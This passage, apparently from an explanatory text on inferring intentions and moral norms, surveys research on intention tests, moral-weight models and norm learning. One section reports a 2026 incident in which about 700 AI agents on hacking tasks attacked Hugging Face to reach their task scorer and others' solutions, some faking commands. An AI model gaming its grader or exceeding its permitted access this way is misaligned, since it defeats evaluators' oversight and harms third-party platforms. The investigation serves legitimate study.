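Ward and colleagues applied the behavioral definition to an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trying to get the coin would have behaved the same as one trying to reach the end, so an observer could not tell from the training levels which goal the agent had learned.

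The researchers who trained the agent then put the coin directly in front of it, which almost guaranteed that it would get the coin. The agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. They also trained a second agent on levels with coins in many different places. When the coin was right in front of this agent, it no longer headed for the end, so it had intended to get the coin.

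The result for the first agent shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have carried on, just as the hostile driver takes the lane to save time even when the fence is doomed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every combination of outcomes. However, they also found that the agent ignored coins in other places, which makes it unlikely that it wanted the coin at all.

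Language models are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can guarantee an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt. Ward and colleagues did this with GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

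In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already said the word. If the user said "apple", it kept trying. This control shows that GPT-4 did not stop simply because the user had mentioned a fruit.

In the most instructive test, which went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, at a user's request, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

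Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the mention changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Teaching the user was unintentional under the first explanation but may have been intentional under the second.

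A control prompt could have narrowed this down if the user had mentioned that the instructions were for C-4 without claiming to know them already. If GPT-4 had refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, rather than the guarantee. The village has the same problem, because drivers also learn about the fence from its announcement about the contractor. It should compare drivers who know only about the fence with drivers who also know about the contractor. The formerly unaware driver takes the lane 5% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, which shows that he cares about the fence.

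These GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest. Each one rests on a few printed exchanges, even though a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The difficulty with the C-4 test also applies to newer models, because any sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information.

### How hard was the agent trying?

A court investigating a crash usually has one record of what happened and can't test the driver again. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for such cases that compares what the agent did with the most and least harmful things it could have done.

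At each moment s, a program calculates three probabilities of reaching the harmful event. P_max is the probability if the agent does everything it can to cause the event, P_min is the probability if it does everything it can to avoid it, and P_agent is the probability under the agent's actual policy. From these, the program computes the scope of agency, σ, and the intention quotient, ρ (rho):

σ(s) = P_max − P_min

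ρ(s) = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much difference the agent could make. The intention quotient is 1 when the agent acts exactly as it would if it wanted the event, and 0 when it acts exactly as it would to avoid it. For a sequence of moments, the program averages the scope of agency and takes a weighted average of the intention quotients, giving more weight to moments with more agency.

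Applying the method requires choosing thresholds. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required an average agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. If that condition was met, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention, 0.25 or less as evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, Cano Córdoba (2025) calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. He suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, which is much stricter in a criminal trial than in a civil case.

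In the case study, a simulated car drives toward a crosswalk on a slippery road, and a parked truck hides a pedestrian who is about to cross. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and it hits the pedestrian. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded policies that would stop the car when no pedestrian was within 15 meters.

On the recorded sequence, the intention quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18. The car behaved much as it would have if it had wanted to hit the pedestrian, but even the most careful policy could hardly have reduced the risk, so the result was inconclusive.

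The program then generated counterfactual scenarios that kept the movements of the car and pedestrian the same but changed how slippery the road was, where the slippery patch lay, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck blocked the view. For each scenario, it recalculated the likely outcomes of the car's policy. With five extra scenarios, average agency rose to 0.33. With 20, it reached 0.50 and the quotient was 0.84, enough to count as evidence of intention.

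The researchers repeated the analysis for three different driving policies. On the recorded sequence, nobody could have told them apart with any confidence. The thesis explains how he had designed each one:

| Policy | Scenarios, including the recorded one | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | evidence of intention |
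| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | evidence against intention |

The verdicts match the drivers' designs, which is encouraging but not a strong test, because the researchers built both the drivers and their environment. Cano Córdoba notes that a more thorough validation would compare the quotients with people's judgments of the same drivers.

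### Why indifference can look like intention

In the simulation, a reckless driver who doesn't care about the pedestrian scored lower than a malicious one. Cano Córdoba argues that recklessness and negligence produce middling quotients, especially in counterfactual scenarios. A malicious driver waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is and so often misses them.

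But a fence doesn't move, so at the turn into the lane a driver can either make the damage certain or avoid it completely. The scope of agency is therefore 1, and the intention quotient equals the probability that he takes the lane. On the first trip, that probability is 0.98 for the hostile driver, 0.88 for the unaware driver and 0.73 for the indifferent one. By the thresholds in the car study, the unaware driver's score counts as evidence that he intended the damage, and the indifferent driver's score falls just short. If the drivers always took the better route, all three would score 1.

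Extra scenarios would help tell the drivers apart. Averaged over an ordinary trip and one with the toll, the quotients are 0.86 for the hostile driver, 0.57 for the unaware driver and 0.43 for the indifferent driver, so only the hostile driver passes the threshold. But the method generates extra scenarios only when the record is inconclusive, and the unaware driver's record counted as conclusive. A learner should therefore vary the situation even when the first answer looks clear.

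This method cannot use the most useful intervention for identifying side effects, which is to make the harm certain whatever the agent does. If the fence is coming down anyway, P_max and P_min are both 1, so the scope of agency is 0, the quotient is 0 divided by 0, and the scenario gets no weight. A high quotient shows that the agent's behavior was well suited to causing the harm, but not that the harm was the reason for it. For example, when Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, he also makes the destruction of Alice's car as likely as possible, so the quotient is high even though he acted for the money.

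False beliefs cause a similar problem. Cano Córdoba imagines a self-driving car that misreads 30 on speed-limit signs as 80. It speeds up where the limit is lowest, so the method scores it as if it intended to break the limit. He defends the method by pointing out that this car is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. That danger is a good reason to recall the car, but a learner trying to work out whether a norm excuses honest mistakes needs to tell the two cases apart. It could do so by giving the car the correct limit and seeing whether it slows down.

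The method also needs a correct model of the world and the agent's full policy, including what it would do in situations that never occurred. An investigator may be able to get a self-driving car's policy by running its software, though Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that a neural network would first have to be translated efficiently into a suitable form. Nobody can get a human driver's policy this way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning could estimate an unknown policy from observed behavior. But a record of ordinary trips may contain little evidence about the unusual situations in which the drivers would act differently.

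The thesis adds a definition of commitment based on Cohen and Levesque's idea of a persistent goal. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still undecided, meaning that P_max is not close to 0 and P_min is not close to 1. A hostile driver who gives up when he finds the posts set in concrete can still count as committed, because he could no longer have broken the fence, but a driver who swerves away when he could easily have hit the fence does not. Because the definition uses the real probabilities, it would misclassify a driver who wrongly thought the posts were concrete.

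### Making goals show earlier

All these tests take place after the agent has started to act, and often after the harm. Goal recognition design instead changes the environment beforehand so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced it in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014). They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it has.

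Suppose the fence is 10 steps down the lane, and a driver heading for the farm track can turn off after either 2 steps or 9. Both routes take the same time. A driver who means no harm may stay in the lane for 9 steps, and until then he looks just like one heading for the fence, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 9. If the village closes the later turning, the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 2, and nobody's journey gets longer. A neighbor who sees a truck pass the remaining turning would have 8 steps in which to stop it.

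Keren and her colleagues search for changes of this kind by removing actions without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. Their original method assumes that agents never take a longer route than necessary. Someone who wanted to hide his goal might well accept a detour, so their follow-up paper, *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), allows each agent a limited amount of wasted effort.

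Closing turnings does not help distinguish the hostile driver from the indifferent one, because both drive through the fence on the way home. The village would have to add an option that only one of them wants. Suppose it opens a gate beside the fence, and using the gate takes no extra time. With β = 1, a hostile driver in the lane would still hit the fence 88% of the time, and an indifferent driver only 27% of the time. The gate also helps protect the fence from drivers who don't want to break it, so it is a better intervention than a toll if the village wants to prevent damage as well as learn drivers' intentions.

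### Asking the driver

The easiest intervention is to ask the driver why he took the lane. How informative his answer is depends on how often aware drivers would give the same one. After the first trip, there is a 63% chance that the driver was unaware. Suppose unaware drivers always say they didn't see the fence. If only 10% of aware drivers would also say so, hearing this answer raises the probability that he was unaware to 95%. If 80% of them would, the probability rises to 68%.

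Even a doubtful excuse makes the next trip more informative, because the driver can't use it twice. If he didn't know about the fence and would hate to break it, he should now avoid the lane. The probability that he was telling the truth falls from 68% to 12% if he takes the lane again the next day, and rises to 90% if he takes the road. A learner should therefore record what drivers say and compare it with what they do later.

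People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. So a driver who says he took the lane to save time may believe it and still be wrong. People are probably better at reporting what they knew, so "Did you see the fence?" is a more reliable question than "Why did you do it?", though people can lie just as easily in answering either.

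### Drivers who hide their intent

A hostile driver who knows that people are watching can also mislead them by what he does. Suppose that neighbors scold anyone who takes the lane when it is the slower route, and that a scolding lowers a driver's utility by 3 units. On the trip with the roadworks, the hostile driver's probability of taking the lane falls from 50% to 5%. He will now nearly always take the road like everyone else, so observers learn much less from that trip than before. On ordinary days, when saving time gives him an excuse, he can break the fence as often as he likes. He might even brake hard just before he hits it, to make it look like a surprise.

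The observer can get around this by watching the hostile driver when he thinks nobody is there, or by choosing interventions that don't look like tests. A toll is better for this than an announcement about the contractor, because drivers can take it for an ordinary way of raising money. The observer can also make the act harder to resist. If the driver hates the fence enough, he may accept a scolding for a rare chance to destroy it for good.

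What drivers hide may be a clue to the norm. In a village that punishes drivers for every fence they break, a driver has a reason to hide the damage but gains little from hiding his motive. If drivers readily admit breaking a fence but insist they didn't see it, they probably expect their neighbors to care about intent. The newcomer can infer this without knowing which drivers are lying.

### A case from 2026

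An investigation of AI agents shows how hard it is to establish motives when nobody can repeat the situation. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. They had AI tools read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals, including the agents' written reasoning, and tag each agent's apparent motives. According to the tags, 97 wanted information about the program that scored their tasks or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An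 agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. The agents' beliefs mattered as much as their goals, because they had already worked out how to produce answers that would have earned full marks but wrongly thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked commands, although the fakes that METR found were all small and obvious tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to cover whether agents would have done something worse under different circumstances, which this one did not. A natural counterfactual test would have been to give the agents the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model and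 the investigators could not query it.

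## Learning how people weigh one another's welfare

An observer who learns that a driver wants to spare his neighbor's fence still doesn't know whether the driver would spare a stranger's. That depends on how much weight the driver gives to each person's welfare. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, call a set of these weights a moral theory. Their model describes how a learner could infer other people's weights from their choices and then settle on its own.

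Societies differ in the weights they accept. Some regard hiring a relative as corruption, while others think it shameful to hire a stranger instead of your own brother. A child can't learn its society's weights case by case, because it will keep meeting new people in new situations. The learner in the model therefore looks for general reasons to care about someone.

### Six principles

The model starts with an agent who cares only about itself. If Rᵢ(s) is the welfare that agent i experiences in outcome s, this "level-0" utility is

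U⁰ᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s)

A "level-1" agent also takes other people's level-0 utilities into account:

U¹ᵢ(s) = w_self × U⁰ᵢ(s) + (1 − w_self) × Σ αᵢⱼ × U⁰ⱼ(s)

The sum runs over all other agents, and αᵢⱼ (alpha) is how much agent i values agent j. The definition is recursive because one agent's utility includes the utilities of others. A level-2 agent would count other agents' level-1 utilities, so it would also care about the agents its friends care about. The simulations use level 1.

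A list of separate values for particular people would be no help with strangers, so the model calculates αᵢⱼ from weights on general principles. There are six, counting the weight on oneself:

- **Self:** the agent's own welfare.
- **Kin:** relatives.
- **In-group:** people who share a group that the culture treats as morally relevant, such as a nationality or religion.
- **All people:** everyone else, whoever they are.
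- **Direct reciprocity:** particular people with whom the agent has a cooperative relationship, such as friends.
- **Indirect reciprocity:** members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends.

The formula adds up the weights of the principles that apply:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ w_p × f_p(i, j)

Here w_p is the weight agent i puts on principle p, and f_p(i, j) is 1 if the principle applies to the two agents and 0 if it doesn't. The six weights are positive and add up to 1. A cousin from the same village, for example, gets the weights for kin, in-group and all people. The extra term φᵢⱼ (phi) stands for feelings that the principles don't explain, such as love or hatred for a particular person.

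Agents then make noisy-rational choices. Their expected utility is the average of U¹ over the possible outcomes, weighted by the real probabilities rather than the agents' beliefs about them.

To infer these weights, the learner needs a prior. The model assumes that people in the same group g have similar weights:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(W_norm, Σ)

Each person's set of weights Wᵢ varies around the group's average, W_norm, and Σ is the amount of variation. The prior is hierarchical because the learner doesn't know the average in advance and infers it together with the individual weights. After watching a few villagers, the learner can estimate the village's average and use it to predict the weights of villagers it has hardly seen.

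The learner can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but must infer reciprocity from behavior. Its prior favors few direct relationships and gives each person a fixed chance of belonging to the cooperative community.

### Inferring a kin weight from three choices

Suppose a storm has flattened two fences, one belonging to a driver's sister and one to a stranger, and the driver has time to mend only one. He gains nothing from mending either. The learner is given his weight on himself, 0.5, and has to infer how he divides the other 0.5 between kin and all people. It starts with equal probability on three possible kin weights, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4.

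The sister counts both as kin and as a person, so her total is 0.5 in every case. The stranger counts only as a person, at 0.4, 0.25 or 0.1. The advantage of mending the sister's fence is therefore

0.5 × (0.5 × sister's gain − w_all × stranger's gain)

The learner sees three such choices, on different days and with different amounts at stake. With β = 1, its beliefs change as follows:

| Observed choice | Kin weight 0.1 | Kin weight 0.25 | Kin weight 0.4 |
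|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gives his sister 8 units, not a stranger 12 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| Gives his sister 8 units, not a stranger 24 | 3% | 23% | 74% |
| Gives a stranger 60 units, not his sister 8 | 4% | 28% | 68% |

The second choice is the most informative, because a driver with a low kin weight would rarely make it. The third changes little, since even the driver who favors kin most would help the stranger 73% of the time when so much is at stake.

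The learner can now make predictions about relatives it has never seen. Before the first choice, it gave a 34% chance that the driver would help a brother gain 8 units rather than help a stranger gain 24. After the third choice, it gives a 55% chance.

This assumes that he helped his sister because she is his sister. He may be especially fond of her, which would make φ high and leave his kin weight low. Seeing how he treats another relative would help settle this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention a similar ambiguity about people who are kind to a few outsiders. Such people may be impartial, or they may favor their own group and happen to have some outsider friends.

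### A simulated society

The researchers tested the model on an invented society of 20 agents in two equal groups. Each agent had one relative and a few reciprocal relationships. Learners watched the agents make two kinds of choice. In one, an agent could give up some of its own welfare to give another agent a larger benefit. In the other, it chose which of two agents would benefit. The computer drew new amounts each time, so no two decisions were alike.

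The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its relatives and members of its own group. It quickly inferred these agents' weights and which agents belonged to the cooperative community. It was slower to find the direct relationships and made more mistakes about them, because there were so few. It also remained quite uncertain about the weights of agents in the other group, whom it seldom saw.

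This simulation and the others in the paper show that a learner of this kind could infer a moral theory from biased evidence. They involved no children, so they don't show that children do this. The conditions were also favorable, because the agents chose exactly as the learner assumed, and the learner was given the amount of welfare at stake in each decision. A newcomer watching villagers would have to estimate how much a fence matters to its owner.

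### Adopting the values of others

Knowing other people's weights doesn't determine which weights to adopt. The model includes two ways of deciding. The first, external alignment, is to move closer to the values of people one values. The learner chooses the weights w that maximize

− Σ αᵢ × Σ (w_p − wᵢ_p)²

The inner sum adds up the squared differences between the learner's weights and person i's weights over the six principles. The outer sum runs over all the people, and αᵢ is how much the learner currently values person i. The best choice is an average of everyone's weights in which the people the learner values most count most.

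A child might start out attached only to its caregiver and copy the weights the caregiver gives to other people's welfare. If the caregiver gives weight to the in-group, the child will start to value other villagers and copy their weights too, averaging everyone's weights by how much it values each person. Suppose the child values the caregiver at 1 and nine villagers at 0.1 each. If the caregiver's weight on kin is 0.6 and the villagers' is 0.2, the child's will be (1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 1.9, or 0.41. If the child values the caregiver at 10 instead, its weight on kin will be 0.57.

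The simulations showed the same pattern, with strongly attached learners ending up with their caregiver's values and weakly attached learners ending up close to their group's average. When the researchers added an attachment to a saintly figure who cared about everyone, learners mixed that figure's values with their caregiver's, and the saint's values dominated if the attachment was strong enough. An attachment to a demagogue could narrow people's concern in the same way.

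External alignment only averages existing values, so it can't explain how a society comes to care about people whom hardly anyone in it cared about before.

### Fitting values to attachments

The second process, internal alignment, can produce new values. Here, the learner tries to make its principles agree with how it feels about particular people. It chooses the weights that maximize

− Σ (αᵢ − Σ w_p × f_p(i))²

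In this formula, αᵢ is how much the learner currently values person i, including any special feelings. The inner sum is how much the learner should value that person under the new weights.

Suppose one of the 20 agents puts a weight of 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on its in-group, so the ten outsiders get no weight. It then befriends one outsider, with an attachment of strength 1. The best fit for the "all people" weight is the average value it puts on the ten outsiders, which is now 0.1. The in-group weight falls to 0.4, since in-group members get both weights and their total should stay at 0.5.

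If the agent repeats the process, the "all people" weight rises to 0.2, because the formula adds the friendship on top of the new weight. After five rounds, the agent's principles value everyone else equally. One friendship changes the agent's principles this much partly because its strength is assumed to be 1. The weights add up to 1, so the friendship counts for more than any principle can.

The paper's simulations also used attachments of strength 1, and the result depended on whom the learner came to love:

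| New attachment | Weight moves toward |
|---|---|
| Member of the in-group | in-group |
| Outsider in the cooperative community | indirect reciprocity |
| Outsider who is not in that community | all people |

The paper calls the last case loving a sinner. Unlike a saint, a sinner has no values the learner wants to copy, so the learner can make sense of its love only by deciding that everyone matters. The paper's example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man who escaped slavery, conflicts with the racial attitudes Huck grew up with.

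Hatred had the opposite effect. Learners who began with impartial values and came to hate someone in their in-group narrowed their concern to relatives and direct reciprocity.

People can also remove an inconsistency without changing their principles. The paper describes a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. He might extend his concern to gay people in general, but he might instead treat his child as an exception or love the child less. The simulations allow only changes in the weights.

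### Moral change over generations

To study how values change over time, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had each generation of learners observe the previous one, infer its values and align their own with them. The first generation placed most of its weight on the welfare of kin and in-group members.

When a saintly exemplar influenced 25% or 75% of the agents in one generation, the society's values changed immediately, and more so at 75%. The change lasted but didn't grow. Values kept shifting only if the exemplar also influenced later generations, as a saint might through stories.

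Other runs had no exemplar, and a fraction of the agents in each generation formed a new attachment to someone besides their caregiver. In some of these runs, they attached to someone at random, so about half the attachments crossed group lines. In others, they were more likely to attach to those they met often, who were mostly in their own group.

| Agents forming an attachment | With anyone | Mostly with people they meet | No internal alignment |
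|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per generation | very little change | almost no change | little or no change |
| 25% per generation | impartial values dominate after 3 generations | impartial values overtake after about 10 | little or no change |

At 15%, random attachments also led to a complete shift, but only after many generations. Without internal alignment, learners formed the same attachments but didn't revise their principles to fit them, and the society barely changed. So in this model, friendships between groups aren't enough to shift a society unless people also dislike being inconsistent.

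The researchers also started a society with impartial values and had its members form attachments mostly within their own groups. Their values didn't narrow, because someone who already cares about everyone can love a relative without inconsistency. The paper calls this a moral ratchet. But these runs included only positive attachments. Since hatred narrowed the values of individual learners, a society in which many people came to hate outsiders might well return to narrower values.

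### Tests on real choices

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a related model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each scenario, the car can either stay on course and kill one set of characters or swerve and kill another.

The model describes the characters by 18 features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor", and by circumstances such as crossing on a red light. It multiplies each feature by the visitor's weight for it and adds up the results to get the utility of each option. The visitor then makes a noisy-rational choice between the two, with β = 1.

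As in the 2017 model, each person's weights vary around a group average. This version also learns which weights are correlated, so evidence that someone values infants suggests that they value pregnant women too.

The data came from 10,000 visitors, who made 13 decisions each. The researchers drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. The first gave each character a separate weight, and the second put weights on the abstract features. Both used the same weights for everyone. The third gave each person individual weights but had no group prior. The full model's predictions improved as the sample grew, and the comparisons showed that abstract features, individual weights and the group prior each improved predictions. Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies but did not state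 the percentages.

The model also helped predict how long people took to decide. Across 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people answered more slowly when the model put their probability of swerving close to 50%. In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues built a later version that accounts for this by assuming that people accumulate evidence for each option until they are ready to choose. They fitted it to 6,500 decisions by 500 people and report that it predicted both choices and response times.

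Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, applied the 2018 model to another dataset and got 82% accuracy. The data came from 201 people in Germany who drove a virtual car and had to choose between two lanes that both contained obstacles, mostly people. The drivers had also rated general rules, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Using these ratings in each driver's prior raised accuracy to 85.5%, although the results varied considerably between test sets.

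Sivill also questions the assumption that people's values follow a normal distribution around a group average, and got better predictions with a prior that allowed for more variation. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) supports this criticism with simulated respondents. When the respondents' weights had a skewed distribution, a neural network predicted their choices better than a hierarchical Bayesian model, even though the Bayesian model was given the population's true average and variation. A normal distribution would also be a bad fit for a village divided between people who care only about relatives and people who care about everyone.

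A much larger test used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) first gave each character a single weight, shared by all respondents, and predicted 71.9% of choices. Adding penalties for swerving and for saving people who were crossing illegally raised this to 75.6%. They then looked for cases where a neural network disagreed with their model and added principles to cover them. The final version reached 76.8%, the same as the network. Welfare weights therefore accounted for most of the model's accuracy, but people also seemed to follow rules that the weights leave out.

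One of the discrepancies concerned blame. Suppose people must choose between saving a girl and an old woman. If we add a woman to each side, a model that sums weights predicts the same choice, because the additions cancel out. People treated the two cases alike when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, they were less likely to save her side if it included an adult. A separate experiment mostly confirmed the pattern. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not know they are doing wrong. If so, choices about whom to save depend partly on what people think the potential victims knew.

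None of these tests involved respondents' relatives or friends, and none tested how people acquire their values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) provides the best evidence that people infer one another's weights in a Bayesian way. In its experiments, a chooser picked one of two ways to allocate payoffs between two people, and another participant predicted the choice and then saw it. A model that updated probabilities over continuous weights matched the predictions more closely than non-Bayesian models and over 15,000 models that sorted people into types. Most choosers gave a stranger's payoff positive weight but counted their own about nine times as much. By design, the study left out intentions and covered only payoffs.

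### What welfare weights leave out

Suppose two drivers are each delivering medicine worth 10 units to a patient, and each destroys a fence worth 5 units to its owner. The first driver crushes a fence that juts into the lane. The second gets stuck in mud and breaks up a fence to put the boards under his wheels. Neither gains or loses anything himself, and everyone involved is a stranger. If both drivers put 0.5 on themselves and 0.5 on all people, the two acts get the same score:

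0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 1.25

The damage is a foreseen side effect for the first driver and a means for the second, so only the second breaks the rule "never crush a fence on purpose", if crushing includes breaking. But changing the weights changes both scores by the same amount, so no set of weights can separate the two acts. A learner that can learn only weights therefore could not learn this rule from any number of observations.

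Accidents cause a different problem because this model, like the maze models, assumes that agents know the facts. The learner would therefore mistake the unaware driver's ignorance for indifference to the fence's owner. If the learner cared about this driver, it could then adopt that indifference through external alignment, even though the driver never felt it.

The model also represents hostility awkwardly. The weights on principles can't be negative, so it can represent the hostile driver only by giving him a negative φ toward the neighbor. Stanley and colleagues, who allowed negative weights, found antisocial preferences more common than previously estimated. However, a negative weight shows that someone would welcome a harm, but not that they intended it.

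Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch a possible extension in an appendix, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's own utility:

U⁰ᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) − δᵢ × Dᵢ(a)

Dᵢ(a) measures how badly action a violates a rule the agent cares about, and δᵢ (delta) is how much the agent cares about such rules compared with outcomes. Since observers can infer intentions from actions, the rule could forbid harming someone as a means. With a penalty of 4 units for breaking a fence on purpose, the second driver's score falls from 1.25 to −0.75, while the first driver's stays the same. The simulations don't include this penalty, and the paper leaves the question of how people learn rules of the form "do not intend X" to other work. A learner using the extension would have to estimate each driver's intention before calculating the penalty, and would still have to find out whether the village has such a rule.

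## Learning which rule applies once intent is uncertain

A penalty for breaking fences on purpose would treat the two drivers with the medicine differently, but a newcomer doesn't know whether the village has such a rule. The newcomer can find out through Bayesian rule induction. The learner lists the rules a community might have, works out how people would probably behave under each, and uses Bayes' rule to favor the rules that best predict what it observes.

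### Inferring rules from behavior

Suppose a rule against crushing fences makes anyone who knowingly breaks the rule feel 3 units worse. A driver who knows about the fence but cares only about time saves 2 units by taking the lane. With β = 1, he takes the lane 88% of the time without the rule and 27% of the time with it. If he takes the road, the odds in favor of the rule rise by a factor of 6, because the rule would explain why he gave up 2 units.

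Oldenburg and Tan built a learner on this idea. They started from Markov games, a mathematical model in which several agents act step by step in a shared world and collect their own rewards. In their norm-augmented Markov games, each agent also assigns probabilities to the norms that everyone might be following, and loses reward for breaking a norm it believes in:

reward with norms = ordinary reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of breaking it × (1 if the agent's behavior breaks it, 0 if not)

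A norm can be a prohibition, such as not entering another agent's land to get apples, or an obligation with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once more than 30% of the river is dirty, the cleaners must clean it within 20 steps. The learner assumes that the other agents know the norms and make noisy-rational choices, and it updates each norm's probability separately, as if that norm were the only one.

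In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. It had to pick out those norms from 68 candidates without seeing any punishments. A norm counted as learned once the learner gave it a probability of at least 95%. The learner found an average of 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it learned were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps.

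One real norm obliged farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. This was hard because farmers had to chase the cleaners, and the learner often concluded that there was no such norm. Its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan say that a better learner would distinguish people who fail to follow a norm from people who have no norm. Inverse planning could help, since a farmer who chases a cleaner is probably trying to pay.

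The learner also came to believe that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. No agent ever broke this imaginary rule, because they cleaned the river before it got that bad. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Similarly, if the lane floods every winter, nobody crushes the fence, and a learner who overlooks the flood may attribute this to a rule. Updating each norm separately made the problem worse, because the learner couldn't use one norm to explain away the evidence for another.

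### What people conclude from a few examples

People often learn a rule from a few violations that someone points out to them. Psychologists explain this with the size principle, which May (2023) illustrates with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but a given series of low rolls has a probability of (1/6)¹² with the six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with the ten-sided one, so the odds favor the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 460 to 1.

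Rules work the same way if each example is a random draw from all the ways of breaking the rule:

P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of ways to break the rule)ⁿ

The narrowest rule that covers all the examples therefore gains on wider ones with every example.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used this to explain why people think many rules forbid causing a harm but not allowing it. Suppose half the ways of breaking the wide rule "don't cause this harm or let it happen" involve letting it happen. Each example of someone breaking the rule by causing the harm then doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, "don't cause this harm". Four such examples multiply the odds by 16, even though nobody has said that allowing the harm is acceptable.

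In their experiments, one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants applied a rule to omissions only if the examples included omissions.

If one example only doubles the odds, though, a learner with no prior preference should be 67% sure of the narrow rule. People may already expect rules to be narrow. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people learn this expectation from the other rules they know. The paper calls it an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like. In its studies, people who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome, and three such rules had more effect than one.

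A simple model predicts this pattern. If a learner starts with no idea what share of rules are wide, the probability that the next rule is wide is (wide rules seen + 1) / (rules seen + 2). This gives 67% after one wide rule, 80% after three wide rules, and 20% after three narrow rules.

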